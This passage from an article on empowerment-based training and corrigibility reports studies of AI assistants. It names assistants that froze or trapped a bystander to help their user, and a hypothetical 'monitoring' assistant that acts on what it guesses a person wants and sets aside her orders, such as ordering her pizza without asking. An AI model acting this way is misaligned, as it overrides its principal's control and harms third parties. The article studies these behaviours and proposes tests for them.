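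The remedy is to train the assistant to complete the obvious part of a program and leave the next real decision to the programmer. Ellis and colleagues took a finished program, cut it at a random point and used a language model to estimate how likely the following text was. They then trained the assistant to write the longest stretch whose total probability stayed above a threshold, about 80% in their simulations.

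The link to empowerment is an inequality. If a is what the programmer types next and s is the later text,

I(a; s) = H(a) − H(a | s) ≤ H(a),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. Predictable typing has low entropy, so it can't have much empowerment, and the programmer loses little by letting the assistant do it.

In simulations, a larger language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. The trained assistants raised its success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline that used ordinary fine-tuning. Ellis and colleagues then had 18 people try two assistants without knowing which was which. Both used an 8-billion-parameter model. One had the new training, with a much lower threshold of about 6%. The other lacked that training, and its suggestions were capped at 20 tokens (words or parts of words).

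| | Trained for empowerment | Untrained, capped at 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% of participants | 22% |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |

These results are encouraging for a small study, but people may just have preferred fewer and shorter interruptions. Unlike the simulations, the human study did not include baselines with shorter suggestions. Eleven of the 18 participants preferred the trained assistant's suggestions on relevance, but that could easily be chance.

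The estimator could not distinguish an obedient assistant from a monitoring one, because H(a) measures only how unpredictable a person's actions are, not whether they have any effect. If we know nothing about a queen's tastes, her order is equally hard to predict whether her servants obey it or throw it away. This matters little in Ellis and colleagues' model of a text editor, because whatever the programmer types goes into the file.

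It would matter more in the applications they suggest next, in which an assistant predicts someone's action and takes it for her. Alice orders pizza 90% of the time, above the 80% threshold, so an assistant that knew her habits would order it before she spoke. She has lost little if she can cancel the order, but if she can't, the assistant has become a monitoring AI.

### One person's power at another's expense

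All these assistants serve one person, and the measure leaves out anyone else present. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander with his own goals. On grids of 5 by 5 squares, an assistant moved boxes to help a user. The paper measured the bystander's effective empowerment over three steps and counted him as disempowered if he had less of it than he would have had with an assistant that acted at random.

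The researchers tested two objectives, raising the user's empowerment and inferring her goal, on 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant can do | Raises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
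| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Sometimes the assistant harmed the bystander by getting in his way. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box that held him there because freeing him did not benefit the user.

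The 96% came from assistants that froze the bystander whenever he moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant inferring the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise. The other assistant's estimate of the user's empowerment already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop him. If they are right, he was safer because of a modelling choice that wasn't made to protect him. The baseline also complicates the comparison, since an assistant acting at random presumably freezes the bystander sometimes, which makes it easier for another assistant to harm him less than the baseline does.

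Yang and colleagues also tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where helping only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new objective increased his power in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached her goals less often. Unlike Heitzig and Potham's formula, a plain sum also lets a large gain for one person outweigh another's loss of their last option.

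Harms's AI would also have the bystander's problem, because the measure covers only the principal's power. The principal could order the AI to look after other people, but otherwise the formula would give it no reason to.

### A test with conflicting orders and wishes

Yang and colleagues come closest to distinguishing obedience from monitoring. They point out that a person who has lost influence may still reach the same places if somebody else is taking him there, and that their measure would register the loss. Their definition includes people's goals in the state of the world, so it would give a monitoring AI no credit. But as in the table of queens, it would also give obedient servants little credit when people act predictably.

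None of the four groups reports testing an assistant that worked out what people wanted and ignored their actions. Their assistants could hardly have behaved this way, because they could learn what a person wanted only from her actions. An office assistant that reads its user's messages before she gives it an instruction can also learn what she wants from those messages.

Researchers could test this with simulated principals. They would give each principal a wish that shows in her messages, choose her order at random, independently of that wish, and build one assistant that follows the order and another that follows the messages. An estimator that gave both assistants the same score would be a poor training target for corrigibility, even if people enjoyed using the resulting assistant. The test would take little compute compared with training a large model, and researchers could run it without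 accepting Harms's formula.

### Corrigibility research in 2026

In 2026 Harms began managing a new Corrigibility Research Fund, which planned to give at least $200,000 that year, about half in grants and half in prizes for finished work. More than 100 people and groups applied in the first round, which closed on 23 August, and eight received a total of $132,000. Most of the projects rely more on examples and experiments than on formulas. The largest grant, $35,000, went to Ian Kahn, who is building a behavioural benchmark for corrigibility and will try to fine-tune open models with corrigibility as their only goal. Ben Saudek received $3,000 for a smaller attempt at the same kind of training.

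As Harms describes them, none of the eight projects is meant to measure a person's power over an AI's results. The closest is Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu's project, which has $20,000 for eight weeks' work on a formal definition of corrigibility. They plan to base the definition on things researchers can observe, such as system prompts and records of corrections, and to check their proofs by computer. Harms was unsure they would make progress. He also listed formalising corrigibility mathematically among the promising directions that almost nobody had proposed to work on.
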